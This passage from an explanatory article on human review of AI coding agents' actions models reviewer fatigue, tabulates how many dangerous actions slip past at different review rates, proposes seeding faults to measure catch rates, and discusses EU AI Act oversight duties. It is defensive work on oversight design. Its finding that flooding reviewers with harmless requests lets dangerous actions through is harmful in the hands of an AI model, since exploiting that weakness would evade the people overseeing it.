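r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

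C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, and then her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review. It is 60% at the 45th review and reaches the minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Dangerous actions can now get through if the guard sends too few actions for review, because some dangerous ones never reach the person, or if it sends too many, because harmless requests use up her attention before the dangerous ones arrive. Turan applied the model to the 125 actions mentioned earlier, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or a block.

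| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan stresses that this result comes from a model, not from a study of people. He assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and the decline in safety follows from that assumption. The model's reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, whereas real overseers make mistakes when fresh and can take breaks. The actions were also deliberately difficult, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work.

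The result also depends on how the guard chooses actions for review. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the dangerous actions she sees, so an extra review does harm only by pushing other dangerous actions further back in the queue. If the guard chose actions at random, reviewing more of them would never reduce the expected number of dangerous actions caught. The model therefore supports removing reliably harmless requests, but not cutting requests indiscriminately.

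A company could seed faults at random positions in the working day and compare catch rates after, say, ten and 100 reviews, which would replace the assumed curve with a measured one. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall from 17% to 5% would take about 100 faults at each position, which is feasible for a large team.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stay alert to automation bias. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. Many coding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk category.

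The article sets no minimum catch rate or other measure of whether overseers resist automation bias. A company could tell its staff about the bias and still not know whether they catch anything, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions don't prevent the bias. EU airport rules, by contrast, require extra training for screeners who catch too few planted images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that at many airports these screeners must also pass a test before they return to screening.
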